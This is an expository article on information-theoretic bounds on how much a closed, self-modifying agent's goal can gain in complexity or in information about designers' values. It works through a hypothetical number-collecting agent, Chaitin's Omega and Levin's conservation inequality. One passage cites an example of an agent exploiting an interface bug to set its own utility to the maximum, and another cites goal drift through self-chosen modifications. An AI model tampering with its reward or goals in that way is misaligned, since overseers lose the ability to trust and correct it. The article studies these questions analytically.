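# Information-theoretic limits on how goals can change under self-modification without outside input

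## Self-modification, goals and description length

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. If it also pursues a goal stored in memory it can write to, it can change the goal too. Information theory, the mathematics of how many bits it takes to describe or transmit something, limits such changes when the program receives no outside input. These limits affect how elaborate a goal can become and whether it can come to match values that nobody put into the program at the start.

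A small hypothetical agent, the collector, runs on a sealed computer and builds a list of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Its memory holds its own code, the list so far, some scratch space and a goal string of exactly one million bits. A 1 at position i of the goal string means that adding i to the list earns a point, and a 0 means that adding it loses a point. The string starts with 1s at the prime positions and 0s everywhere else, so the collector initially collects primes. From time to time, one part of the code searches for a faster way to do the work and overwrites the old version with the new one. The machine doesn't protect the goal string, so the instruction that overwrites a slow loop can also overwrite the goal.

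The seed, s_0, is the program, stored knowledge, workspace and goal that make up the collector's memory before its first step. The update rule, F, is the processor's fixed cycle of fetching an instruction, carrying it out and moving on. It turns each state into the next, so s_{t+1} = F(s_t), and the collector cannot rewrite it. The goal readout, g, is a fixed computable procedure that maps each state to its goal, so the goal at step t is G_t = g(s_t). For the collector, g copies out the million goal cells.

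The choice of g is a stipulation. If the collector rewrote its code so that it never read the goal cells, g would still return a goal, but that goal would have no effect on what the collector did. Its behaviour alone would not determine its real goal either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that opposite goals can explain the same behaviour about equally simply.

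A system is closed when its later states depend only on its seed, its update rule and, where a statement allows them, internal coin flips. Outside input is anything else that affects the state, such as a camera feed, a patch an engineer types in, or a stray particle that flips a memory cell. A wall clock reading counts as outside input, but a step counter does not, because F advances it the same way every time.

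Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use much the same concepts under other names. They study deterministic systems whose state at any time is a computable function of the initial state and the time. They point out that equal states must then have equal successors, so if the collector's complete state ever matched an earlier one, it would repeat the same sequence of states forever.

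The Gödel machine is closer still to the collector. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that rewrites any part of its software as soon as it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The software is part of the state s, which a hardwired function F acts on at every cycle. The machine can even replace its own utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. Input from the environment arrives in one variable, x, which can change only after the program has executed a special instruction that requests input. A Gödel machine on reliable hardware that never executed that instruction would be a closed system. Some of the tasks Schmidhuber lists would hardly need input, such as proving or disproving, as fast as possible, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

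### Why rewriting code changes nothing in the formalism

This description also covers a program that rewrites itself, because the processor treats the program's code as data, part of the state that F acts on. Suppose that at step 5,000 the collector overwrites an old loop with a better one. Certain memory cells then hold the bits of the new loop instead of the old one, but F is the same function as before. The state at step 5,001 is still F(s_5000), and each earlier state was produced the same way, so s_t is the result of applying F to the seed t times.

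Turing's universal machine works this way. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* explains that any computing automaton has a description of finite length, and that a single fixed automaton can read such a description and imitate the automaton described. The fixed automaton can be small. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* notes that an interpreter has constant complexity but can run a program of any complexity, because the extra complexity is in the data that describes the program.

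The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had reached a more general version in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). By a system's organization, he meant the rule that takes its present states into future ones. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarizes the argument. If the rule depends on the current state, the system is following a different rule from the one first written down, but that rule is just as fixed. If the rule depends on an external input, the system is no longer organizing itself. If the source of that input is counted as part of the system, the first case applies again.

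A poster named Denis (2008) made the point more bluntly on the SL4 mailing list, calling self-rewriting "only an illusion". The example was a recursive program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It keeps a stack of pending moves, and someone who watched only the stack could mistake it for a program that keeps altering itself, though the real program doesn't change. Denis's claim is right about F but goes a little too far about agents, since changing the collector's code does change what the collector does next.

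*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal model of self-modifying agents. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, and each action both does something to the world and names the policy that will choose the next action. The natural names are finite bit strings, which a program interpreter built into the model turns into policies. Names are logically necessary because a policy's outputs include choices of policy, so if an agent could choose directly among all policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and an agent can only switch to one that some finite string describes. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead.

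### Measuring a goal in bits

Every goal string the collector could hold is a million bits long, but some have much shorter descriptions than others. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a separate marker. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

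Take three goal strings for the collector.

- **A million zeros.** Every number costs a point. The shortest program amounts to "print 0, a million times". It needs a short fixed part plus the number 1,000,000, which the self-delimiting code that Grünwald and Vitányi use can write in about 30 bits.
- **The first million binary digits of pi.** Someone reading the string would see no pattern in which numbers it favours. The program is still short: a routine for the digits of pi, with the same 30 bits to say where to stop.
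- **A million flips of a fair coin.** Here, almost certainly, no program does much better than one that contains the string and prints it, so K is about a million. The reason is a count. At most 2^m strings can have descriptions of m bits or fewer, while there are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length. The chance that the flips happen to have a description even 20 bits shorter than the string itself is below one in a million.

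Like the zeros and pi, the collector's original goal has a short description, since a few lines of code can generate the primes. *Goal content* means the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal, K(G_t), which measures the length of its shortest description, not its worth. The coin-flip goal has the most goal content of these examples, though it is hard to imagine anyone wanting it pursued.

Shannon's older measure, entropy, is unsuitable here because it describes a source of messages, not any one message. If a designer tosses a coin to choose between two goal strings, the entropy of the choice is one bit, however complex each string is. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Kolmogorov's comparison between a stream of congratulatory telegrams, where probabilities make sense, and a single novel, where it is unclear what the probabilities would be. A particular agent's goal is more like the novel in this respect.

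*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier proposal by Kosoy that measures goals this way to score how goal-directed a policy is. For each candidate utility function, the method takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well by that function as the policy being scored, then subtracts the complexity of the function. The score is the largest difference across all candidates. It is high when a short goal accounts for behaviour that would otherwise take a long program to specify. A random policy scores near zero, while AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward with unlimited computation, scores infinity.

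K depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. Putting a Java-to-Lisp translator in front of a Java program turns it into a Lisp program, and the reverse also works. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a string's complexities in the two languages can therefore differ by at most twice the combined length of the two translators, which is the same for every string. Statements about K therefore hold "up to an additive constant", written O(1).

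The constant hardly matters for goals with long descriptions, but for a goal of a few dozen bits it may be larger than everything else in the equation. A contrived language could even describe any one goal in a single bit by building that goal into the interpreter. The limits on goal content therefore matter mainly for goals that need long descriptions, which presumably include a full statement of what a system's designers care about.

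No program can compute K for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the short proof, a precise form of Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than thirteen words". Suppose a 10,000-bit program P did compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, call P on each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds one million bits. This second program contains only P, a loop and the number one million, so it might be 10,200 bits long. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so P cannot exist.

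Any file compressor still gives an upper estimate of K(x). A machine with enough time could also run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has so far printed x. This estimate falls towards K(x) and eventually reaches it, but in general nobody can tell when it has. Neither the collector nor its designers have a general method for working out its goal content, but theorems can still bound how much that content may change.

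Comparing an old goal with a new one takes two more quantities. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y for free. The algorithmic mutual information is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the two strings as a pair. It counts the bits that a joint description saves over two separate ones.

Let y be a goal string generated by coin flips, with K(y) about a million bits. If x comes from a fresh set of flips, y doesn't help in printing x, so K(x|y) is about a million bits and the mutual information is close to zero. If x copies the first half of y and uses fresh flips for the rest, the two share about half a million bits. If x is y with every bit inverted, a tiny program turns one into the other, so K(x|y) is a small constant and the mutual information is about a million bits, the maximum possible.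 Yet every number that earns a point under y loses one under x. Mutual information measures how much of their description two goals share, which doesn't show whether they agree.

K(x,y) is approximately K(x) + K(y|x), the description length of x plus that of y once x is known. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the equation holds up to a constant only if y is described given the shortest program for x, which carries slightly more information than x because it also reveals the value of K(x). With x alone, the equation can be off by an amount on the order of the logarithm of the complexities, which is tens of bits for million-bit strings.

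### Where the questions came from

The subject has no founding paper. Its theorems come from algorithmic information theory and its questions from two separate discussions about machines that change themselves, so some of the limits on goals are published results and others are short derivations from them. One discussion is about whether a sealed machine can improve itself at all. Von Neumann observed in 1948 that an automaton needs a correspondingly large instruction to build something larger than itself, though he also thought that automata above a certain threshold of complication could build "higher entities". Ashby was less hopeful. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes his conclusion that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense", meaning that it changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. In a 2008 exchange on SL4, Matt Mahoney proposed reserving the term recursive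 self-improvement for systems that use no external information beyond what they started with. A Twitter user, @atroyn, has since argued from Kolmogorov complexity that such improvement is impossible.

The other discussion is about values. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems will tend to write their goals down as explicit utility functions and protect them, though some exceptional systems will want to modify theirs. Everitt and colleagues give an example of how such a modification could go wrong. An agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and it sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) describes a slower failure, in which an imperfectly rational agent drifts from its original goal through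 modifications it chose itself. None of this work measures how many bits a change of goal requires.

Measuring goal content by description length raises three questions. The first is whether goal content can grow. The collector starts with the primes, which a few lines of code describe, and it is not obvious whether enough computation without outside input could leave it with a goal as hard to describe as a million coin flips. The second is whether goal content can shrink, and whether the machine must then still hold the lost bits somewhere. For example, a collector that started with the coin flips could overwrite them with zeros. The third is whether the goal can change while the amount of content stays the same. Inverting every bit of the goal string would do this, since K(G_t) would stay the same to within a constant, so a limit on goal content alone cannot rule it out.

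## How much new goal content a closed system can produce

Goal content can grow in a closed system, but usually very slowly. Anyone who has the collector's seed, its update rule and the number of steps it has run can recompute its present state. Those three items therefore describe the state, so the state's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than their combined length. Nearly all of that length is the seed, which was there at the beginning.

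### Running the system again

For a deterministic system, the bound is

K(s_t) ≤ K(s_0) + K(F) + K(t) + O(1).

The proof is a program that prints s_t. It has four parts, one after the other:

- a control routine;
- the shortest program that prints the seed, s_0;
- the shortest program that prints code for the update rule, F;
- the shortest program that prints the step number, t.

The control routine runs the other parts, applies F to the seed t times and prints the result. Each part is self-delimiting, so the program needs no separators. The control routine is the same for every system and every t, so its length is part of the O(1) term. The length of this program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for s_t.

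Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give this argument for the states of computable dynamical systems. The version for goals is a short derivation from it. Add the shortest program for the goal readout, g, and have the control routine apply g to s_t before printing:

K(G_t) ≤ K(s_0) + K(F) + K(g) + K(t) + O(1).

K(g) is tiny here because the collector's readout only copies out a million cells, but a different readout could have a large K(g). A readout that combined those cells with a built-in table of a million random bits would return a million-bit goal even if the collector's memory held only zeros. Whoever chose g would have supplied all of that content.

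The bound compares the later goal with the whole seed rather than with the first goal, so it limits only goal content that was nowhere in the seed. Suppose the collector starts out collecting primes but also has a file of a million recorded coin flips in its stored knowledge. A single loop could copy the file into the goal cells, and goal content would jump from a few hundred bits to about a million, though the system as a whole would have gained almost no information.

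It also assumes that the system flips no coins as it runs. If the system does flip coins, the program that reproduces its state needs a record of the results, at one bit per flip. A collector that flipped a coin for each of its goal cells would gain about a million bits of goal content without outside input. The rest of this section is about deterministic systems.

### The cost of the step number

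Only K(t) grows as the system runs, and a self-delimiting code for whole numbers puts an upper limit on it. The code consists of a row of zeros, the number of binary digits in t, and t itself in binary. The zeros mark how long the digit count is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the code's length as log t + 2 log log t + 1, with logarithms to base 2 and rounded down. For a trillion steps, this is 39 + 10 + 1 = 50 bits.

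A processor that had run a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have reached about step 4 × 10^26. The code for that number is 101 bits long.

Some step numbers have much shorter descriptions, such as a trillion, which can be written as "10 to the 12th". Most numbers of about that size do not. There are only about a billion programs shorter than 30 bits, so at most about one in a thousand of the numbers up to a trillion can have a description that short. The code is also close to the best possible, because K(t) exceeds log t + log log t + log log log t for infinitely many t, as Bédard notes. The bound on a system's content therefore rises unevenly, dropping back almost to the level of the seed whenever the step number has a short description.

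Hernández-Orozco and colleagues answer the objection that K(t) grows too slowly to matter by saying that one second of real time may correspond to an exponential number of steps in the model. This doesn't help if a computable formula converts seconds into steps, because the step number at the end of each second then takes only a constant number of bits more to describe than the number of seconds.

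### Counting goals instead of steps

An agent may run for a trillion steps and change its goal only a few times. Counting goals then gives a tighter bound than counting steps. Number the goals in the order in which they first appear, so that G^(1) is the original goal and G^(i) is the i-th distinct one. A program that receives s_0 for free can run the system forward, apply g after every step, keep a list of the goals so far and stop when the list has i entries. With F and g fixed, this gives

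K(G^(i) | s_0) ≤ K(i) + O(1).

Another short derivation gives this limit. Once the seed is fixed, the agent's future goals form a single list, so any one of them can be specified by its position on that list. A million rewrites add at most 28 bits plus the constant, and ten rewrites add about 6, however many steps come between them.

Suppose the program and stored knowledge of the collector that started with the primes take 200,000 bits to describe. A typical coin-flip goal takes about a million bits. The bound implies that the position of such a goal on the collector's list takes about 800,000 bits to write down, so the collector would have to go through something like 2^800,000 goals to reach it. It could do that in principle, but no physical machine would last long enough.

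This bound cannot be improved in general, except for the constant. A *counter agent* is a version of the collector that treats its million goal cells as one long binary number. It starts with all zeros and adds one at each rewrite, adopting the resulting string as its new goal. Its current goal is therefore the number of rewrites it has made, written in binary, so K(G^(i)) is at least K(i) minus a constant. Its goal content grows as fast as the bound allows, but the added content only records the number of rewrites. After a million rewrites, only the last 20 cells have changed.

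Over 2^1,000,000 turns, the counter agent would hold every goal that fits in its cells, each for a single turn, and would have no reason to stop at any of them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues encounter the same problem in their study of open-ended evolution, the continued appearance of new and more complex forms. If a system counts as open-ended whenever it eventually exceeds every level of complexity, then a program that lists all strings in order qualifies. They consider this definition too easy to meet and propose a stronger one that also forbids large drops in complexity. The counter agent fails the stronger definition because each time it reaches a power of two, its goal is a single 1 followed by zeros, which is very easy to describe.

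### Systems that never repeat

The same paper contains a result that works in the other direction. Take a computable system that never returns to an earlier state, and let t be the first time that a state M_t appears. Then

|K(M_t) − K(t)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the system and its initial state but not on t. Half of this is the bound above. For the other half, suppose someone has the state and wants to know the time. They can run the system from the beginning, compare each state with the one they have, and count the steps until the two match. A description of the state is therefore also a description of the time, give or take a constant. It makes no difference whether t counts the model's own steps or the steps of the computer simulating it, since the authors show that the two numbers are equally complex up to a constant.

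For an agent with a large seed, this result does not usefully constrain K(M_t) until very late, because the constant c includes the complexity of the seed and the update rule. With a 200,000-bit seed, the theorem places K(M_t) within 200,000 bits of K(t), which is only about 50 bits at a trillion steps.

The theorem is also about complete states, so it would still hold if the collector's goal never changed while a step counter elsewhere in its memory kept increasing. But the same argument works for goals if we count distinct goals instead of steps, so the complexity of the i-th distinct goal, K(G^(i)), stays within a constant of K(i). An agent that never stops adopting new goals will therefore eventually exceed any fixed limit on goal content.

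Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, so K can grow without any growth in structure. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore also use a measure called sophistication. It splits a near-shortest description of a string into a program, which captures the regularities, and an input, which supplies the patternless rest. Only the program counts, so a sequence of a million coin flips has almost no sophistication.

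Their main theorem applies this and related measures to a system that repeatedly becomes *adapted* to an environment, meaning that a short program can recover a description of the environment from the system's state. If some program can compute when this happens, infinitely many of the adapted states score very low, at most on the order of log log i for the i-th state. Structure can therefore grow without large setbacks only if no program can compute those times. They conjecture that the same is true of every measure that gives random strings low scores, but mention a known algorithm that may be a counterexample.

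### Stopping at a test

So far we have assumed that the agent keeps changing its goal. If it instead settles on a final goal after some changes, how much that goal can contain depends on how the agent comes to stop changing it.

Suppose the seed contains a test that a program can carry out on any state, and the agent freezes its goal the first time a state passes. The program that reproduces the final goal no longer needs the step number. It can run the system forward, apply the test at each step and stop when the agent does. So

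K(G_final) ≤ K(s_0) + K(F) + K(g) + O(1),

and the search can take as long as it likes without adding anything. If the test is not in the seed, its own complexity goes on the right-hand side.

For example, a counter agent told to stop at the first goal with exactly 500,000 ones will go through 2^500,000 − 1 rewrites. It ends with a goal of 500,000 zeros followed by 500,000 ones, which a one-line program can print. This goal has far less content than the half a million bits that the size of the step number would allow, because a step number picked out by a short test also has a short description.

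Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove the corresponding statement about time. If an algorithm can decide whether a system has reached the condition it is heading for, then the time when the system first reaches it is no more complex than the algorithm, the system, the initial state and the environment together. (A closed agent has no environment to include.) So if that time is far more complex than the system, initial state and environment together, no short algorithm can decide whether the system has reached the condition.

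### Settling without a test

An agent's goal can also stop changing without any test that shows when it has stopped. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself whenever it proves that a rewrite would help, may make its last change of goal and then keep searching for proofs. No general procedure can determine whether another change will come, so the machine and its designers may never know that the goal is final.

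The bound from counting goals still applies, where i is the position of the last goal. A Gödel machine that changes its goal five times gains at most a few bits plus a constant. But without a test, i need not have a short description, and in an extreme case the gain is enormous.

The extreme case uses Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when its program is random. In *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, Barmpalias (2017) imagines flipping a coin each time the machine needs another bit of program. A program p of length |p| has probability 2^(−|p|) of being produced this way, so Ω is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all halting programs. Each universal machine has its own Ω.

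No program can compute the digits of Ω one after another, because it could then determine which programs halt. But a program can approximate Ω from below. It runs all programs side by side, giving each more time on every round, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total never decreases, and it converges to Ω.

Suppose an *Ω agent* does this, and its goal at any moment is the first n bits of the running total. Here is an invented run, written in binary, with n = 3.

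| Program that halts | Running total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 000 |
| one of 4 bits | 0.0001 | 000 |
| one of 2 bits | 0.0101 | 010 |
| one of 3 bits | 0.0111 | 011 |
| one of 5 bits | 0.01111 | 011 |
| another of 5 bits, much later | 0.10000 | 100 |

The last program may halt after a billion years in which nothing seems to change. It adds only 1/32 to the total, but this flips all three bits of the goal, from 011 to 100. Someone watching the agent hold 011 all that time could not know that the change was coming, or, once the goal was 100, that it would not change again.

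Read as an n-bit number, the goal never decreases, so it can change at most 2^n − 1 times and must eventually settle. Nies (2013), in *Calibrating the complexity of Δ⁰₂ sets via their changes*, shows that an approximation to Ω can't change far fewer times than this limit allows. The number of changes becomes a vanishing fraction of 2^n as n grows, but no computable approximation keeps it to 2^n / log log n or fewer for every n.

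The goal the system settles on has about n bits of content. Bédard gives the proof. Someone who has the first n bits of Ω can run all programs in parallel until the running total reaches the number those bits express. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. They therefore know the output of every halting program of up to n bits, and can print the first string that is not among these outputs. This string has complexity greater than n. The procedure uses only the first n bits of Ω and a fixed routine, so those n bits can't have a description much shorter than n bits.

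The seed of the Ω agent needs to contain only the number n and a routine for running programs side by side. If n is a million, a few thousand bits would probably be enough. Without any outside input, the agent then goes from a goal of all zeros to one about as hard to describe as the results of a million coin flips.

This doesn't break any of the bounds. The final goal's position i on the agent's list is a number below 2^n that takes about n bits to describe, so K(i) accounts for the whole gain. A designer could not get around the bounds by adding a short test that recognizes the final goal. The final goal would have no more content than the seed and the test combined, so the test would have to be about a million bits long.

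Barmpalias, Fang and Lewis-Pye (2016) report in *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* that, for any approximation that climbs steadily to Ω, the time needed to get the first n bits right eventually outgrows every computable function of n. At any time a physical machine could reach, the million-bit version of the agent would still have a goal with at most about 100 bits beyond its seed, plus the constant.

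People have found the final answer for small n. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined the exact first 64 bits of one Ω by using Java programs to run the machine and proving that the bits would not change again. But Chaitin showed that a formal theory can determine at most a constant number of bits of Ω beyond the theory's own complexity, so an Ω agent that used proofs to check whether it had finished would be limited by the axioms in its seed.

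The extra bits are information about which programs halt. Suppose an oracle could tell us whether any given program halts. After each change of goal, we could ask it about a program that runs the agent until the goal changes again. If that program never halts, the current goal is final. The oracle therefore provides a stopping test for an agent that settles without one. With the oracle, describing the final goal takes no more bits than describing the seed, F and g, plus a constant.

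A sufficiently large number can replace the oracle. Anyone who knew a step count past the settling time could run the agent for that long and read off the goal. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a simple proof of a general theorem of this kind. Let C(x|n) be the length of the shortest program, not necessarily self-delimiting, that outputs the string x when given the number n. The largest value that C(x|n) takes infinitely often as n grows equals the complexity of x with a halting oracle, up to a constant.

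In *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, Epstein (2018) studies computations that may revise their output many times before it settles. Unlike a computation that halts, such a computation can gain more than a constant amount of information about the halting sequence, the infinite record of which programs halt, and the ordinary conservation laws of algorithmic information may fail for it. Epstein proves that they fail by no more than the information the strings involved share with the halting sequence.

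The first few thousand bits of Ω would settle whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, since a short program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. But when the collector uses these bits as its goal string, they only assign points to whole numbers without any pattern. Whether a closed system can gain bits about a particular target, such as the values its designers had in mind, is a separate question.

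The Ω agent also needs unlimited memory, because it keeps more and more programs running at once. A sealed computer has a fixed number of memory cells, so its state must eventually repeat, and from then on it loops. A program can detect the first repetition and, if the goal stays the same throughout the loop, print it as the final goal. The description length of a goal that settles on such a machine can therefore exceed that of the seed, F and g by only a constant, so the Ω agent is not a concern for any real computer. Detecting the repetition might take far longer than the age of the universe, but running time does not affect description length.

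### What the constants hide

Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices of programming language would give complexities that differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands". *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes this remark and collects later attempts to find actual figures. John Tromp, using a very compact language based on combinatory logic, compressed a universal interpreter to 425 bits, but the constant he obtained for one of the basic inequalities about pairs of strings was still 1,876 bits. For practical languages, the paper roughly estimates constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, based on interpreters that fitted into a few kilobytes on 8-bit computers.

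Chaitin wrote out several of the relevant programs in a version of LISP. In *A New Version of Algorithmic Information Theory*, combining a program for x with a program for y to print both costs 140 bits. The proof at the start of this section combines programs in the same way, so its control routine might cost a few hundred. The routine that turns the first n bits of Ω into something of complexity greater than n is longer, at 4,431 bits. A version in *The Limits of Mathematics* takes 1,883 bits and gives

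K(first n bits of Ω) > n − 1,883.

For an Ω agent with n = 1,000, this guarantees nothing. With n = 1,000,000, the constant subtracts about 0.2 per cent.

The step number contributes about 100 bits at most in any run that could physically happen, and the constant is probably larger than that. So the difference between 28 bits for a million rewrites and 50 bits for a trillion steps matters little in practice. The final goal can contain what was in the seed plus perhaps a few thousand bits, or a few tens of thousands if the language is clumsy. That is about 1 per cent of a million-bit goal, but far more than the full length of a goal with a short description. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a collector switching from the primes to the squares, the even numbers or the digits of pi, because the descriptions of all these fit easily within the constant.

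Bauwens and colleagues show how to make chosen constants small by modifying a universal machine so that any hundred or so selected operations add only 10 bits each to a description's length. One could select the operation "run this system until its i-th goal", and the constant in the bound on K(G^(i) | s_0) would shrink to about 10. This is legitimate, but it changes the unit of measurement. Goals that this particular system produces early on now have shorter descriptions because the machine has F and g built in. The descriptions of other goals grow by at most 10 bits.

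One part of the argument doesn't depend on a constant or a choice of language. A deterministic collector that has rewritten its goal a million times from a given seed has held at most 1,000,001 different goals, out of 2^1,000,000 possible goals.

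## Why a closed system cannot learn about values it was not given

A goal can be complicated without being the goal anyone wanted. Suppose one of the collector's designers marked about half of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 as favourites, on no particular principle, and recorded the marks in a notebook as a string of a million bits. The designer meant to copy this string into the goal cells but never did. The string is a *target*, h, meaning a particular goal specified independently of the system. If the collector fills its goal cells with coin flips, it will have about as much goal content as the notebook. But its goal will match the notebook on only about half of the numbers, roughly as many as a goal of all zeros would.

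A goal that shares almost no information with h cannot agree closely with it, because h is so irregular. Sharing a lot of information doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since even an inverted copy of the notebook shares all of its information. Each coin flip adds one bit of content to the goal, but almost no information about the notebook.

### The limit on average

The simplest version of the limit uses Shannon's theory, so it needs probabilities for what the notebook might contain. The seed can depend on the notebook, because the designers write the seed. After that the system runs alone, so the notebook can affect later states only through the seed. In the notation of probability theory this is a Markov chain:

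h → s_0 → s_t.

The goal G_t is a function of s_t, so it adds one more link. The data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its Shannon information about anything else, then gives

I(h; G_t) ≤ I(h; s_0).

The semicolon marks Shannon's mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that this quantity depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. A deterministic computation cannot turn one state into two, so it can only rename states one to one, which leaves the information the same, or merge some of them, which leaves it the same or reduces it.

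Applying the theorem to goals takes a short derivation, which assumes that there is a probability distribution over h and that any internal coin flips are independent of both h and the seed. The independence assumption might fail if the collector took its "random" bits from the timing of the designer's keystrokes.

Suppose the designer's marks were as unpredictable as coin flips, and the seed contains the first 1,000 marks from the notebook but no other information about it. The collector can get those 1,000 right. Whatever it computes, it will average 499,500 right on the other 999,000, for a total of 500,500. This average is the same after a trillion steps as after one, because the inequality has no term for running time. However, the step at which we check must not depend on h. If someone who had read the notebook stopped the machine when its guesses happened to match well, that decision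 would be outside input.

The assumption about probabilities is harder to accept for people's values. These are more like the novel in Kolmogorov's example than the stream of telegrams, because it isn't clear what the alternatives were or how likely each was.

### The limit for a single target

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found a version that needs no probabilities for the target. He published it in 1974 without proofs. For any algorithm A and any finite strings x and y such that A produces an output from x,

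I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c_A.

The colon denotes algorithmic mutual information. A(x) is the output of A on input x, and c_A is a constant that depends on A but not on x or y. For the collector, x is the seed, y is the notebook, and A runs the machine and reads off its goal.

Levin (2026) proves this in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, and gives the intuition: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Vereshchagin (2019) extends the proofs to infinite sequences in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, where the constant is the length of the shortest program for A plus a fixed number of bits.

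Grünwald and Vitányi give a short proof, in which each step holds up to an additive constant. Here s is the seed, G is the later goal, and s* and G* are their shortest programs.

1. One way to describe h, s and G together is to describe G first and then use it to describe h and s separately. So K(h,s,G) ≤ K(G) + K(h|G*) + K(s|G*).
2. K(G) + K(s|G*) is the complexity of the pair s and G, which also equals K(s) + K(G|s*). Substituting gives K(h,s,G) ≤ K(s) + K(G|s*) + K(h|G*).
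3. Describing all three strings takes at least as many bits as describing h and s, which takes K(s) + K(h|s*). Cancelling K(s) leaves K(h|s*) ≤ K(G|s*) + K(h|G*).
4. The information that s has about h is K(h) − K(h|s*), and likewise for G. So I(G:h) ≤ I(s:h) + K(G|s*).

The last term is the number of bits it takes to get from the seed to the goal. A program that runs the system for t steps and applies the goal readout will do it, so

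I(G_t:h) ≤ I(s_0:h) + K(F) + K(g) + K(t) + O(1).

The proof depends on its use of shortest programs. Kolmogorov's original 1965 definition of mutual information, K(a) − K(a|b), used the plain string b instead of its shortest program. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, points out that the inequality is false for that definition, even when A only cuts off half of a.

K(t) is again at most about 100 bits for any run that could physically happen. With no time limit, the counter agent, which adds one to its goal at every rewrite, would eventually hold the notebook's string, and its goal would then share a million bits with h. This is consistent with the bound because the rewrite number t, written in binary, is the notebook's string, so describing t takes about a million bits.

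*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes a similar point about Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to a particular book would generally be as complex as the book's text.

The counter agent could keep the right goal if it had a test for that goal, but the test would have to contain the missing information. This makes searching for values different from searching for ability. A short program can search for a capable system by trying candidates on hard problems whose answers are easy to check, but it can't search for a system that shares the designer's taste in numbers unless it already has a way to check for that taste.

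As with goal content, the constants make the bound useless for simple targets. If the designer's favourites were the square numbers, the collector could find them by chance or by trying a few short rules.

### Flipping coins

An agent that flips coins might get lucky, so Levin's inequality for random processes limits the odds instead of ruling out a gain. In Vereshchagin's version for finite strings,

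E[2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y)] ≤ 2^(I(x:y) + c_A).

Here z is a random string drawn from a distribution that the algorithm A computes from x, ⟨x,z⟩ is x and z together, and E is the average over all possible values of z. Because the average is of 2^I rather than I, a gain of 20 bits counts about a million times as much as no gain, so large gains must be very rare to keep the average down. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 2^(−d) chance of exceeding 2^d times its average. So the chance of gaining more than d bits about y, beyond the constant, is at most 2^(−d).

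Suppose an agent has 1,000 goal cells, all zero, and overwrites them with 1,000 coin flips. Its goal content rises by about 1,000 bits. Let h be a different 1,000-bit string, unrelated to the seed. The chance that the new goal has more than 20 bits of information about h, beyond the constant, is at most 2^(−20), or less than one in a million.

We can check this by counting matches. The flips will agree with h in about 500 places. Agreement in 600 places would shorten a description of h by about 29 bits, minus the few bits needed to record the number of matches. The chance of 600 or more matches is less than one in a billion.

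If the agent repeats all its coin flips a million times, it will probably hold a goal that matches h unusually well at some point. But if nothing in the seed distinguishes that goal from the others, the agent has no basis for keeping it. Picking one of the million goals without looking at h is another random process, so the same inequality applies to the result.

### No information from nothing

In 2026, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland proved a related theorem about machine learning, "No information ex nihilo". They asked whether an engineer could write a program that predicts data much better than Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. The engineer starts with a store of information q, which might include the whole web. New code r then uses q and unlimited coin flips to produce a predictor p for the data x.

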